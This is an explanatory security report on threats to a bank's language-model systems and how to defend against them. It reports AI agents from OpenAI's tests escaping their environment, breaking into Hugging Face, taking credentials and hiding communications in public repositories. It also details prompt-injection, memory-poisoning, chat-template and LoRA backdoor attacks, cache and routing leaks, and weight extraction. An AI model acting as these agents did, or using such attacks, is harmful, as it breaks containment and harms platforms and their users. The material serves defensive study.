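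*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that models without an enforced separation between instructions and data can't prevent every injection. Part of the argument is that a finite amount of training can't cover the infinite number of ways to word an instruction. Even if the proof is sound, it only rules out perfect prevention and doesn't show how often attacks will succeed, which is what a bank needs to know.

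### Designs that separate instructions from data

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls labels and written warnings useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". Newer designs build the separation of trusted from untrusted text into the model's calculations. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a learned gate to each attention head. The gate multiplies a token's influence by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the surrounding software has marked the token as trusted.

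Suppose an attention head gives the user's request and a planted instruction equal scores, so each gets a 50% share. If the gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request's share rises to 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, and the planted instruction's share falls to 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9%. Other heads can learn to leave their gates open, so the model can still summarise the document. The design adds only 46,080 numbers to a model with 70 billion weights, and only the added numbers are trained.

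To test the gates, the team trained another language model by trial and error to write injections that work. They compared the gates with no defence and with SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to prefer the user's instructions. In InjecAgent, a standard test, an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The table gives the strongest attacker's success rate in each case, and the accuracy on a knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt.

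| Defence | Attack success, GPT-OSS-20B | Attack success, Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge test, GPT-OSS-20B | Knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 68.3% | 56.3% |
| SecAlign | 85% | 82% | 59.4% | 16.1% |
| Attention gates | 10% | 1% | 67.2% | 54.8% |

The team also tried ASIDE, which alters the internal codes of untrusted tokens so that the model can tell them apart from trusted ones. With ASIDE, GPT-OSS-20B scored 52.1% on the knowledge test and completed only about 10% of tasks in one agent test, because it had trouble using tools.

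The designers ran these tests themselves, and there are signs that their attacker could be stronger. The attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from, and it was less effective against the gates than an attacker trained against SecAlign. A better search might well push the success rate above 10%. With full access to the weights and enough computing power, the team's attack passed 50% against the gates too, using about three times as much computation as an attack on the undefended model. The gates also depend on software that marks trusted text correctly, and they can't help when an assistant is supposed to follow instructions in a document.

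The standard InjecAgent attacks, which are a fixed list, never succeeded against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, but the trained attacker succeeded 97% of the time. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a good score on a fixed list about how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

### Poisoned document stores and agent memory

An assistant that fetches documents from a store converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and adds the closest passages to the prompt. An attacker who can write to the store needs a passage that is close enough to the question to be selected and that leads the model to the wrong answer.

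*PoisonedRAG* (Wei Zou and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can often control a model's answer to a question by adding a few passages to the store it retrieves from. With five planted passages per target question, in stores that held up to millions of genuine ones, models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the store offered little protection because the system retrieved only the five passages closest to the question, and the planted ones could fill all five places.

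One design change is to have the model answer separately from each passage and then take a vote, as Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024. With five passages, an attacker would need to control at least three to win the vote. Voting would fail against five planted passages unless the system also limited how many could come from one source. Voting also requires an extra model run for each passage, and it works badly for questions whose answer is spread over several documents.

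Some agents add a further risk because they save records of past tasks in their own memory and look up similar ones later. Shen Dong and colleagues (2025) attacked such agents as ordinary users, with no direct access to the memory. Their requests led the agent to save records containing misleading reasoning, which it retrieved when a different user asked about a related subject. More than 95% of their attempts to plant a record succeeded, and in most tests over 70% of the victims' requests went wrong as the attacker intended.

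The memories in such experiments may be unusually easy to poison. Balachandra Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on agents that handle medical records. They found it much less effective when the memory already held genuine records on the same subjects, as one would expect if planted records must compete for a limited number of places.

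Giving each user a separate memory stops one user from poisoning another's, but it also prevents the agent from learning from its work for other users. A malicious web page can still get an instruction saved in the memory of the user who asked the agent to read the page. That instruction remains after the conversation ends, until somebody deletes the record.

### Requests that share a server

A maliciously altered model can copy data between the requests in a batch. Some standard designs also let one user's request affect another's, usually to increase speed.

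Each expert layer of a *mixture-of-experts* model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to one or a few of them. To spread the work evenly, some designs cap the number of tokens an expert accepts from each batch. If a batch of 64 tokens goes to eight experts and each may take 25% more than an equal share, the cap is 1.25 × 64 ÷ 8 = 10 tokens. Once an attacker's tokens have filled an expert, another user's token routed to it in the same batch must skip it or go to a different expert, which may change that user's answer. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov and Itay Yona, 2024) demonstrated this attack on a small scale.

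The same three researchers and Nicholas Carlini then used the effect to read another user's prompt. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), the attacker guesses the victim's next token and includes the guess in their own request. If the guess is right, the two tokens tie for a place in an expert. How the software breaks the tie changes the attacker's own output, which confirms the guess. The attack took about 100 queries per token on a two-layer model. It also assumed that the attacker could repeatedly share a batch with the victim, which would be hard to arrange on a busy commercial service.

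Removing the cap, or applying it to each user's tokens separately, stops both attacks, because other users' tokens no longer affect where a token goes. The load is then less even, so some processors wait while others finish. This seems tolerable, since DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its large V3 model never drops tokens.

Shared caches leak information about customers' prompts through response times. When many prompts begin with the same text, a server can save its calculations for that text and reuse them, so the answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and time the reply. A fast reply means somebody has recently sent a prompt that began the same way. If a bank's prompts started with the payee's name, an attacker might learn whether the bank had just screened a payment to a particular company.

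*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) found signs that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. Several providers made changes after the researchers warned them. Providers can prevent leaks between customers by giving each one a separate cache, or a secret value that the server includes when it looks for a match. They then have to repeat some calculations they could have reused. Customers can still benefit from their own earlier prompts, but the leak between colleagues in the same organisation remains.

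Timing can also reveal information to someone who only watches the network. Chat services usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or trained classifiers on this traffic. Across 28 models, the classifiers often recognised a chosen sensitive topic almost perfectly. Padding the packets, sending tokens in larger groups and adding dummy packets all made recognition harder, but none stopped it completely, and they added traffic or made the display less fluent. A screener that returns one word in a packet of fixed size reveals much less to such an observer.

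### Output scores that reveal the model's interior

A language model's last hidden layer outputs a list of d numbers, h. To score each possible next token, the model multiplies h by a table of weights, W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the scores, W·h, can vary in far fewer independent ways than there are tokens.

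A tiny example has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden layer of two numbers, a and b:

| Token | Row of W | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | a |
| 2 | (0, 1) | b |
| 3 | (1, 1) | a + b |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 2a − b |

Whatever the prompt, the third score is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. All score lists therefore lie on a two-dimensional plane inside a four-dimensional space. In general, W·h is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so the score lists span at most d dimensions. Someone who collects more than d lists can count how many are linearly independent, and unless W is unusually degenerate, that count equals the width of the hidden layer.

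The lists also reveal W, except for an unknown d-by-d mixing of its columns, because they define the space those columns span. No one can recover the mixing from the scores alone, because applying a mixing to W and its inverse to h leaves every score the same.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that recovered some of the weights of commercial language models. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers used the bonus to push chosen tokens into the top five, recorded their probabilities and corrected for the bonus, repeating this until they had values for every token. For under $20, they recovered the final weight matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation, and confirmed hidden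 widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they did not publish, and estimated that recovering its final weight matrix would cost less than $2,000.

OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces. The final table is only one layer, so nobody could run a copy of the model from it, but the attack showed that an outsider could read exact weights from a service meant to hide them. Removing the probabilities but keeping the bonus would not have stopped the attack, because the researchers could also infer scores by raising the bonus until a token became the model's answer. This method took many more queries.

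Full scores can also expose the prompt. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Murtaza Nazir and colleagues used the same limit on dimensions to compress the scores from several steps of an answer without losing information. They then trained a model to reconstruct the hidden prompt from the compressed scores. In one test, their method recovered 60% of prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

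Restricting scores makes it harder for honest customers to judge how confident a model is. The bank needs a score to decide which payments its staff should review, but it can keep the score on its own systems and show the sender only whether the payment went through. Because there are only two possible answers, even the full scores would reveal almost nothing about the hidden layer. They would still help a fraudster who was testing different reference lines. A drop from 0.97 to 0.91 would show that the last change helped, which the fraudster couldn't learn from a second refusal alone.

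## Compromised models, adapters and files from outside suppliers

The bank would probably download its language model from a site such as Hugging Face. The download has several parts, and tampering with any of them can do damage.

| Part | What it does | What an attacker can do by altering it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned | Plant a backdoor or make the model worse |
| Structure | Sets the operations and their order | Add a hidden branch that survives retraining |
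| Tokenizer | Turns text into tokens and back | Change what the model reads, or what people read in its answers |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages in the layout the model expects | Insert instructions that nobody sees |
| Adapter | Adjusts the model for one task | Plant a backdoor while the base model stays clean |
| Loading code | Builds the model in the computer's memory | Run any program, with the access rights of whoever loads the model |

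These parts may not all come from the company whose name is on the model. Developers usually release full-size weights, and volunteers compress and repackage them, often in GGUF, a format that puts everything needed to run a model in one file. A bank that chose its model because it trusts the developer may therefore be running a copy that a stranger repackaged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, and that people treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

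### Files that run code when someone opens them

Weights are numbers, but some file formats store instructions with them. PyTorch's traditional format uses pickle, Python's general method for saving objects. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the objects, and a step can call a function. An attacker can add a step that runs a system command as the file loads, before the bank has tested the model. Since version 2.6, released in early 2025, PyTorch has by default refused steps that aren't on a short approved list, but older installations and other tools may still run them.

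Keras, another framework for building models, has a similar weakness in its Lambda layers, which let developers put a small Python function inside a model. Newer versions have a safe mode that blocks this, but Smith and Ingram report that Keras falls back to the old, vulnerable method when a file comes from version 2.12 or earlier, so an attacker can bypass safe mode by supplying such a file.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, contains no instructions to run. The file starts with a list of each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. Unless the loading program has a bug, opening the file can't run an attacker's code. But the format doesn't limit what the numbers make the model do. Converting a pickle file that contained both malware and a backdoored model would remove the malware but leave the backdoor intact. A repository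 with weights in Safetensors format can also include a separate malicious script that users are told to run.

### Confirmed malware and scanner alerts

In May 2026, researchers at HiddenLayer found a fake version of OpenAI's privacy filter on Hugging Face. Its loading script downloaded an information-stealing program onto Windows machines.

Malicious pickle files have also kept appearing. Smith and Ingram cite more than 100 malicious models found on Hugging Face in early 2024 and others found in early 2025. In one case, called nullifAI, the attackers compressed their pickle files in a way that PickleScan, a widely used scanner, didn't handle. According to the security site Tech Jacks Solutions, companies that relied on PickleScan may have accepted these files as clean.

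These are confirmed cases because researchers examined the code and worked out what it did. A scanner alert is much weaker evidence, because a file can break a scanner's rule for harmless reasons, such as calling an unusual but legitimate library. Without a measured false positive rate, nobody can estimate how many attacks the 352,000 findings from Protect AI's scan represent.

The confirmed malware attacked the computer that loaded the model. Ordinary security software has some chance of noticing that kind of attack, but it cannot detect a backdoor that changes the model's answers.

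### Instructions hidden in a chat template

The chat template is a short program that adds the markers separating the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers, and it runs on every request. Fogel and colleagues turned templates into backdoors by adding fewer than ten lines, which follow a simple rule:

- If the user's latest message contains the trigger, prompt = hidden instruction + normal prompt.
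- Otherwise, prompt = normal prompt.

The compromised template puts the hidden instruction where the developer's instructions belong, and models learn to give that position the most authority. Without the trigger, the template produces the same prompt as a harmless one, so tests on ordinary inputs don't reveal the difference.

The researchers tested this on 18 models from seven families. A hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. When the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker, the models did so more than 80% of the time. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same route, with the attacker's instruction placed before either the user's message or the developer's instructions.

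The attack works because the models follow instructions well. Filters for prompt injection don't stop it, because they inspect the user's message or a fetched document, and the attacker's text is in the template. The attention gates that Shilov's team built would probably fail too, because the surrounding software would mark that text as trusted.

A template backdoor is much easier to remove than one in the weights, because the template is readable text that the bank can replace with the original developer's version without retraining anything. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files, so it seems feasible for Hugging Face to review them all and flag new ones. Running the template in a sandbox prevents it from taking over the computer, as templates could in one popular program until a 2024 fix, but it doesn't stop the backdoor, because templates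 normally add text to the prompt.

### Backdoors in adapters

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The adapter leaves a table of weights W unchanged and stores two thin tables, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

adjusted weights = W + B × A

In a model with 1.5 billion weights, W might have 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns, or about 2.36 million numbers. In a rank-16 adapter, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 2 × 16 × 1,536 = 49,152 numbers, about 2% as many as W. An adapter this small may still have room for a backdoor.

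Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that adapters have ample capacity to hold a backdoor. The adapters classified prompts as injection attempts or harmless, so a backdoor would disable a security control. Lelle started with 546 clean training examples and added altered copies of some of the injection attempts. Each copy had a trigger in front, a citation of an internet standard, and was labelled harmless.

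The attack success rate was the share of 60 held-out injection attempts that the adapter classified as harmless when the trigger preceded them. Unintelligible answers also counted as successes, but this rule hardly inflates the results, since a clean adapter scored about 2% under it. The figures below are averages of three runs unless marked otherwise.

| Poisoned examples added | Attack success, 1.5 billion weights | Attack success, 7 billion weights |
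|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 19 | 56% | not tested |
| 23 | 92% | not tested |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

Lelle calls a backdoor reliable when it works more than 90% of the time and varies little between runs. The smaller model reached that point at 23 poisoned examples, equal to 4.2% of the clean data. (The paper's introduction gives 4.2% for 25 examples, which is inconsistent.) The larger model reached it by 15 examples, and perhaps earlier, since Lelle tested nothing between 10 and 15. Below these levels, the backdoor's success depended heavily on chance. With five poisoned examples, it worked 3%, 15% and 58% of the time in the three runs on the larger model. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed above 94% in both models, so the usual test would not have revealed the backdoor.

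In Lelle's scenario, the attacker publishes the adapter and controls all of its training data. They could add 500 poisoned examples as easily as 15, so the low threshold makes little difference. It matters more when an honest company trains an adapter and a contractor or outsider can slip a few records into the data.

A smaller adapter was harder to poison. At rank 8, an attack with 25 poisoned examples succeeded only 53% of the time, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. A company that trains its own adapters could use a low rank as a simple precaution, although an attacker might overcome it by adding more poisoned examples.

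To detect a backdoor without knowing the trigger, Lelle put 21 phrases in front of known injection attempts and recorded how often the adapter classified the attempts as harmless. A narrow backdoor makes this rate much higher for one phrase than for the rest, while a broad one raises the average across phrases. In an adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples, the highest rate for any phrase was 100% and the average was 30%, a gap of 70 percentage points. The clean adapter had a gap of about 2 points.

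Lelle tested this method on 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. It caught all 30 when some of the phrases on the list resembled the trigger, even if the trigger itself wasn't there. When no phrase resembled the trigger, it caught 25 or 26, depending on whether Lelle used the gap or the average, and missed only weak backdoors made with 15 to 19 examples. The alarm threshold from the smaller model also worked on the larger one.

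Resemblance to the trigger helps because the model had learned to respond to more than the exact trigger. Other citations from the same series of standards also activated the backdoor, but similar citations from other standards bodies mostly didn't. A small Llama model trained on the same data responded to the trigger's opening word instead. When the trigger was a longer phrase made of common words, nothing else on the list activated the backdoor, and the gap measure failed entirely unless the list included that phrase. The defender has to guess roughly what the attacker chose, and which guesses work may depend on the base model.

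The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because Lelle set the threshold using the same four clean adapters. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, a detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would pass all four about 6% of the time. The threshold was a gap of 2.5 percentage points, or only one or two changed answers out of 60.

Lelle also tried to detect poisoning from the weights alone, by measuring how unevenly an adapter changes different parts of the model. This separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly in the smaller Qwen model. In the larger one, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one in only about 65% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary differences between training runs hid the signal. Both methods need clean adapters for the same task as a baseline. The phrase test also relies on one obvious wrong answer, "harmless", which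 an adapter for writing code wouldn't have.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An honest supplier's model can still be altered before it reaches the bank if somebody breaks into the repository. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the model repository Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off.

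Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset, which exploited flaws in the software that processes uploaded data. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process this data, obtained production passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

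That aim gave them no obvious reason to alter anyone's model, but they had some ability to. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared them with other agents. Another changed a private source-code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it was never merged or released.

Hugging Face says it found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It makes a stronger claim about its own software packages and container images, which it "verified clean". The disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked the models. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company's later technical timeline confirms that the agents had write permissions and reports that no unauthorised software change was shipped.

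The agents wrote to some public dataset repositories. According to OpenAI, they used one to send commands to the machines they had taken over and another to store private data. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. The agents appear to have used the site for storage and communication, not to poison anyone's training data.

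An independent review by Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, focused on how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and did not audit the hosted files. The companies' reports therefore do not establish whether every hosted model and dataset is unaltered. They contain no sign that the agents changed a model, but the investigation's method is undescribed, so this is weaker evidence than a file-by-file comparison with trusted records from before the attack would be.

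### Checking that a file hasn't changed

The bank can make that comparison for its own model if it recorded a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, when it first approved the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If a fresh download's hash matches the recorded one, the file is the one the bank approved, regardless of what happened at Hugging Face in between.

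The bank has to keep the recorded hash somewhere the attacker can't reach, because someone who can replace a model on a web page can often replace the hash printed beside it. The recorded hash also has to cover every part of the download, since the bank won't notice a new chat template if it checks only the weights.

A file's name is weak evidence of what the file contains. During the same tests, OpenAI's agents got an internal software store to save their own container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran this image, but a system that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version. Comparing its hash with the trusted image's hash would have revealed the substitution.

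A GGUF file made by a volunteer has a different hash from the developer's original weights, even if the volunteer converted them honestly, so the bank can't check the file by comparing hashes. It can instead download the original weights and convert them itself with tools it trusts.

### What a valid signature proves

A hash shows that two files are the same but doesn't show who made them. For that, the supplier needs a digital signature. Suppose a company sells the bank an adapter for its fraud screener:

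1. The supplier computes the hash of every file in the package and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with a private key that only it should have.
3. The bank checks the signature with the supplier's public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

If every check passes, the holder of the supplier's key released this package and nobody has changed it since. The checks would still pass if a labelling contractor had planted a backdoor by adding 15 poisoned records before the supplier trained the adapter. The backdoor would already have been in the weights when the supplier computed the first hash, so the signature would be valid for the backdoored file.

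| What went wrong | Result of the signature check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the chat template after release | Fails | Its hash no longer matches the signed list |
| A contractor poisoned the training data | Passes | The supplier signed the weights after the damage |
| A thief signed an altered model with the supplier's key | Passes | The check can't tell who used the key |
| An impostor signed a model with their own key | Passes if the bank accepts that key | The bank never established whose key it was |

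Impostors are a realistic concern. In one exercise, a researcher registered an unverified organisation account on Hugging Face in a company's name, and employees joined it because they believed it was official. The bank should get the supplier's public key, or the identity it signs under, through a separate channel such as the contract. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing whole model packages in April 2025, so suppliers don't have to invent their own method.

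A build attestation adds a record of how the supplier made the file. The system that trained or converted the model signs a statement linking the output's hash to the code, settings and input files it used. If the bank requires attestations from a particular build system, a thief with only the supplier's release key can't produce one. Ordinary software has a standard for this, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), but Fogel and colleagues say open models have nothing equivalent for chat templates.

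An attestation can show which dataset the supplier used, but not that the data was clean. An attacker who controls the system that signs the attestation could also record false inputs. The bank could check a conversion by repeating it from the same inputs and comparing the results. Repeating the pretraining of a large model would cost far too much, and small differences in hardware or software can change the weights even without tampering.

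A bill of materials lists what a product contains. For a model, it should name the exact version of the base model, the adapters, the datasets and the software libraries, preferably with a hash for each. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, both have fields for models and datasets. The list is most useful when someone discovers a poisoned adapter or a malicious library, because the bank can search its lists for every system that uses it instead of relying on each team to remember what it installed.

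The supplier usually writes the bill of materials, and signing it doesn't make it complete or true. An entry such as "public web text" would be accurate for most language models but almost useless to the bank. If the entry instead gives the hash of a specific dataset, the bank can ask where those records came from and who could change them before training.

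## Controlling and screening training data

The bank can trace and protect the data it collects itself without relying on a supplier's assurances. Suppose it is about to retrain its fraud screener on three months of payments labelled by a contractor and on a public collection of scam messages.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on protecting training data. Their guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), lists ten general practices. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, which in the US include banks. Four of the ten practices, such as encrypting files and wiping old drives, mainly keep data secret.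 They do little against poisoning, because a poisoned record does the same harm once decrypted for training.

The table lists the main controls in the order in which the bank would apply them.

| Control | Entry route it closes or narrows | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sources | Unknown datasets; websites that somebody set up to be crawled | Comments and edits on approved sites |
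| Provenance record | None, but it lets the bank find and remove bad data later | Everything |
| Hashes taken at collection | Pictures swapped on lapsed web addresses; changes in storage | Poison that was already there when somebody took the hash |
| Restricted write access | Stolen passwords; employees with no reason to edit the data | False labels from the people whose job is labelling |
| Versioned snapshots | Quiet edits to old records; cleaning scripts that damage data | Poison present since the first version |
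| Quarantine | Short-lived edits; sudden floods of ratings or payments | Poison from an attacker who is willing to wait |
| Screening | Poison that looks unusual or resembles known cases | Poison that looks ordinary |
| Sign-off | Changes between review and training | Anything the reviewers missed |

### From collection to sign-off

The NSA advises using only authoritative sources where possible. The bank can do that, but a developer who needs trillions of tokens can't. For web crawls, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and either removing comments or filtering them separately from the main text.

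NSA recommends keeping the provenance record in a signed ledger that allows additions but no edits. A common way to build one is to include a hash of each entry in the next. If an employee alters entry 40 to hide a change, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Correcting entry 41 breaks the match with entry 42, and so on to the end. An employee who controlled the only copy could recalculate the whole chain, so another team should hold a second copy or the signing key.

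A hash's usefulness depends on who computed it and when. A hash from an image dataset's maintainer can reveal that somebody later swapped a picture, but one that the recipient computes on arrival reveals only changes made after that. If a Wikipedia snapshot already contains a malicious edit when it is hashed, the hash will still be valid. The NSA also wants everyone who later revises the data to sign the revision, which makes it harder for a dishonest employee to deny a change.

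Write access is harder to restrict for labellers, who have to change labels to do their job. The bank can limit each labeller to their assigned records and have a second person label a random sample without seeing the first answer. But a small sample will often miss a small attack. If a contractor mislabels 15 records on purpose and the bank rechecks 5% of all records, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 15 is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Rechecking 10% raises it to 79%. Even if the sample includes one, a single disagreement would probably look like an honest mistake.

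Quarantine means holding new data in a separate store before it can join the training set. If the bank waits several weeks, customers have time to report thefts, and the bank can relabel a fraud that passed as legitimate before the model learns from it. For web data, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. NSA says user feedback used for retraining should meet the same security standards as the original training data.

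The guidance also says that organisations should not store suspicious data. That keeps the data out of training, but it destroys evidence. It seems better to quarantine suspicious records so that nobody can train on them, since confirmed poisoned records can help the bank find more.

Someone other than the person who prepared the data approves an exact snapshot of it. The training system then starts only if the hash of its input matches the hash of the approved snapshot. Without this check, an employee could change records after the review and the approval would still appear to cover them.

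The bank didn't collect the scam messages itself, so it relies partly on the supplier for their safety. The NSA suggests that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that datasets and models are free from "known compromised data". A supplier could honestly sign that without ever having looked for poison. The certificate would be more useful if it named the checks the supplier ran.

### Looking for unusual records

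Developers already filter web text for quality, but quality filters aren't designed to find poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. One comment that passed claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia. The researchers also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but the pass rate didn't rise noticeably.

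The simplest practical detector compares how often each word appears in new and trusted data. If a word appears 30 times in 10,000 new payment records and once in 10,000 trusted ones, the detector flags the new records that contain it. This works well for triggers made of rare characters, but it also flags harmless records that name a new payment app, and it misses triggers made of common words.

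An embedding detector compares records by meaning and flags those that differ greatly from the rest. It can find gibberish or a recipe in a set of payment records. It usually misses fluent false statements about a familiar subject, because they are close in meaning to the true ones.

Two older and widely tested methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look inside a model instead. The defender first trains a temporary model on the suspect data. If the data contains a backdoor, the model has to represent the trigger somehow, and that may separate the poisoned records from the others with the same label. Spectral signatures takes the numbers in the model's last hidden layer, h(x), for every record with one label, finds the direction v along which they vary most, and calculates

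score(x) = ((h(x) − average h) · v)²

Suppose 95 clean records sit at 0 along that direction and five poisoned ones sit at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean record scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25. The defender discards the highest-scoring records, usually 1.5 times as many as they expect to be poisoned, so they also have to guess how many are poisoned. If the poisoned records sat at 1 and the clean ones were scattered between −2 and 2, the scores would not separate the two groups.

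Activation clustering uses the same hidden-layer numbers to sort each label's records into two groups. If one group is much smaller or otherwise looks out of place, the defender treats it as poison. This method also fails when the poisoned and clean records overlap.

### How well the detectors work

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared 12 existing detectors with their own on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They used ten attacks and made sure each had an attack success rate above 90%. The table shows recall, with the false positive rate in brackets, for two of the attacks. BadNets adds an obvious pattern and changes the label. Narcissus makes subtle changes and leaves every label correct. In the last two columns, the largest category had 100 times as many pictures as each of the others.

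| Detector | BadNets, equal categories | Narcissus, equal categories | BadNets, 100 to 1 | Narcissus, 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% (5.6%) | 12.1% (8.5%) | 29.7% (5.3%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% (2.8%) | 9.3% (26.7%) | 39.2% (0.4%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| RPP | 98.5% (5.9%) | 96.1% (19.6%) | 100.0% (9.2%) | 67.4% (18.7%) |

A detector that flags records at random has a recall equal to its false positive rate. Against the Narcissus attack, spectral signatures did only slightly better than random, and activation clustering did much worse. A supplier's claim of 93% recall is therefore of little use unless the supplier names the attack.

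The results for unequal categories matter more to the bank, because genuine payments outnumber frauds 49 to 1 in its test set of 10,000. In the BadNets tests, the simulated attacker gave pictures from rare categories the label of the common one, just as a fraudster would want frauds labelled "legitimate". Even a ratio of 2 to 1 cut the recall of spectral signatures on BadNets to 55.6%. Lin and colleagues explain that these detectors rely on statistics for whole categories, which the largest category dominates. The exact figures won't carry over from pictures to payments, but the bank should test any detector on data as lopsided as its own.

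RPP checks each record separately. It adds random noise to a picture several times and measures how much the model's probabilities change. A trigger tends to keep the model giving the attacker's answer despite the noise, so the probabilities change less than they do for clean pictures. To set the alarm threshold, the defender runs the same test on 100 pictures known to be clean, then flags any picture whose probabilities are as steady as those of the steadiest 5%.

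In theory, this limits the false positive rate to 5% plus 1/101, or about 6%. The measured rate for Narcissus was more than three times that, so at least one of the proof's assumptions evidently didn't hold. One possible reason is that the model had trained on the inspected pictures but not on the 100 reference pictures, which could make its answers steadier on the inspected ones.

RPP also comes with a certificate that guarantees detection if the trigger is larger than a calculated bound. But the calculation takes the trigger as an input, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the guarantee applies. Against a simulated attacker who used weaker triggers and more poison, recall was 99.7% with categories of equal size and 46.5% at a ratio of 200 to 1. It is also unclear what small random noise would mean for a payment's reference line.

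### Comparing records with confirmed cases

A trusted set of clean records is hard to assemble. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned pictures that had altered contents and correct labels. The same study found that five detectors relying on a clean reference set failed badly when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. A single poisoned picture in 100 made one of them worse than guessing.

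SAGE needs fewer verified records, but some of them have to be confirmed poison. It first trains a network on a separate dataset to place similar pictures close together. It then compares each suspect picture with every verified one and takes a weighted vote:

suspicion = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of weights

The verdict is 1 for confirmed poison and 0 for confirmed clean. The weight is exp(τ × similarity), where a higher τ gives the closest matches more influence. If τ = 10 and the matches are one poisoned picture at a similarity of 0.9 and one clean picture at 0.7, the suspicion is e⁹ ÷ (e⁹ + e⁷), or 88%. The vote doesn't require fitting any parameters to the verified records, so a small set of them can't cause overfitting.

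On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test against attacks without a trigger, and those attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It discarded less than 2% of the 50,000 training images, which implies a false positive rate of about 1% or lower. Backdoor attacks were harder to counter. Han and colleagues report that the only other method with a clearly lower attack success rate discarded so much data that the resulting model was less than 50% accurate.

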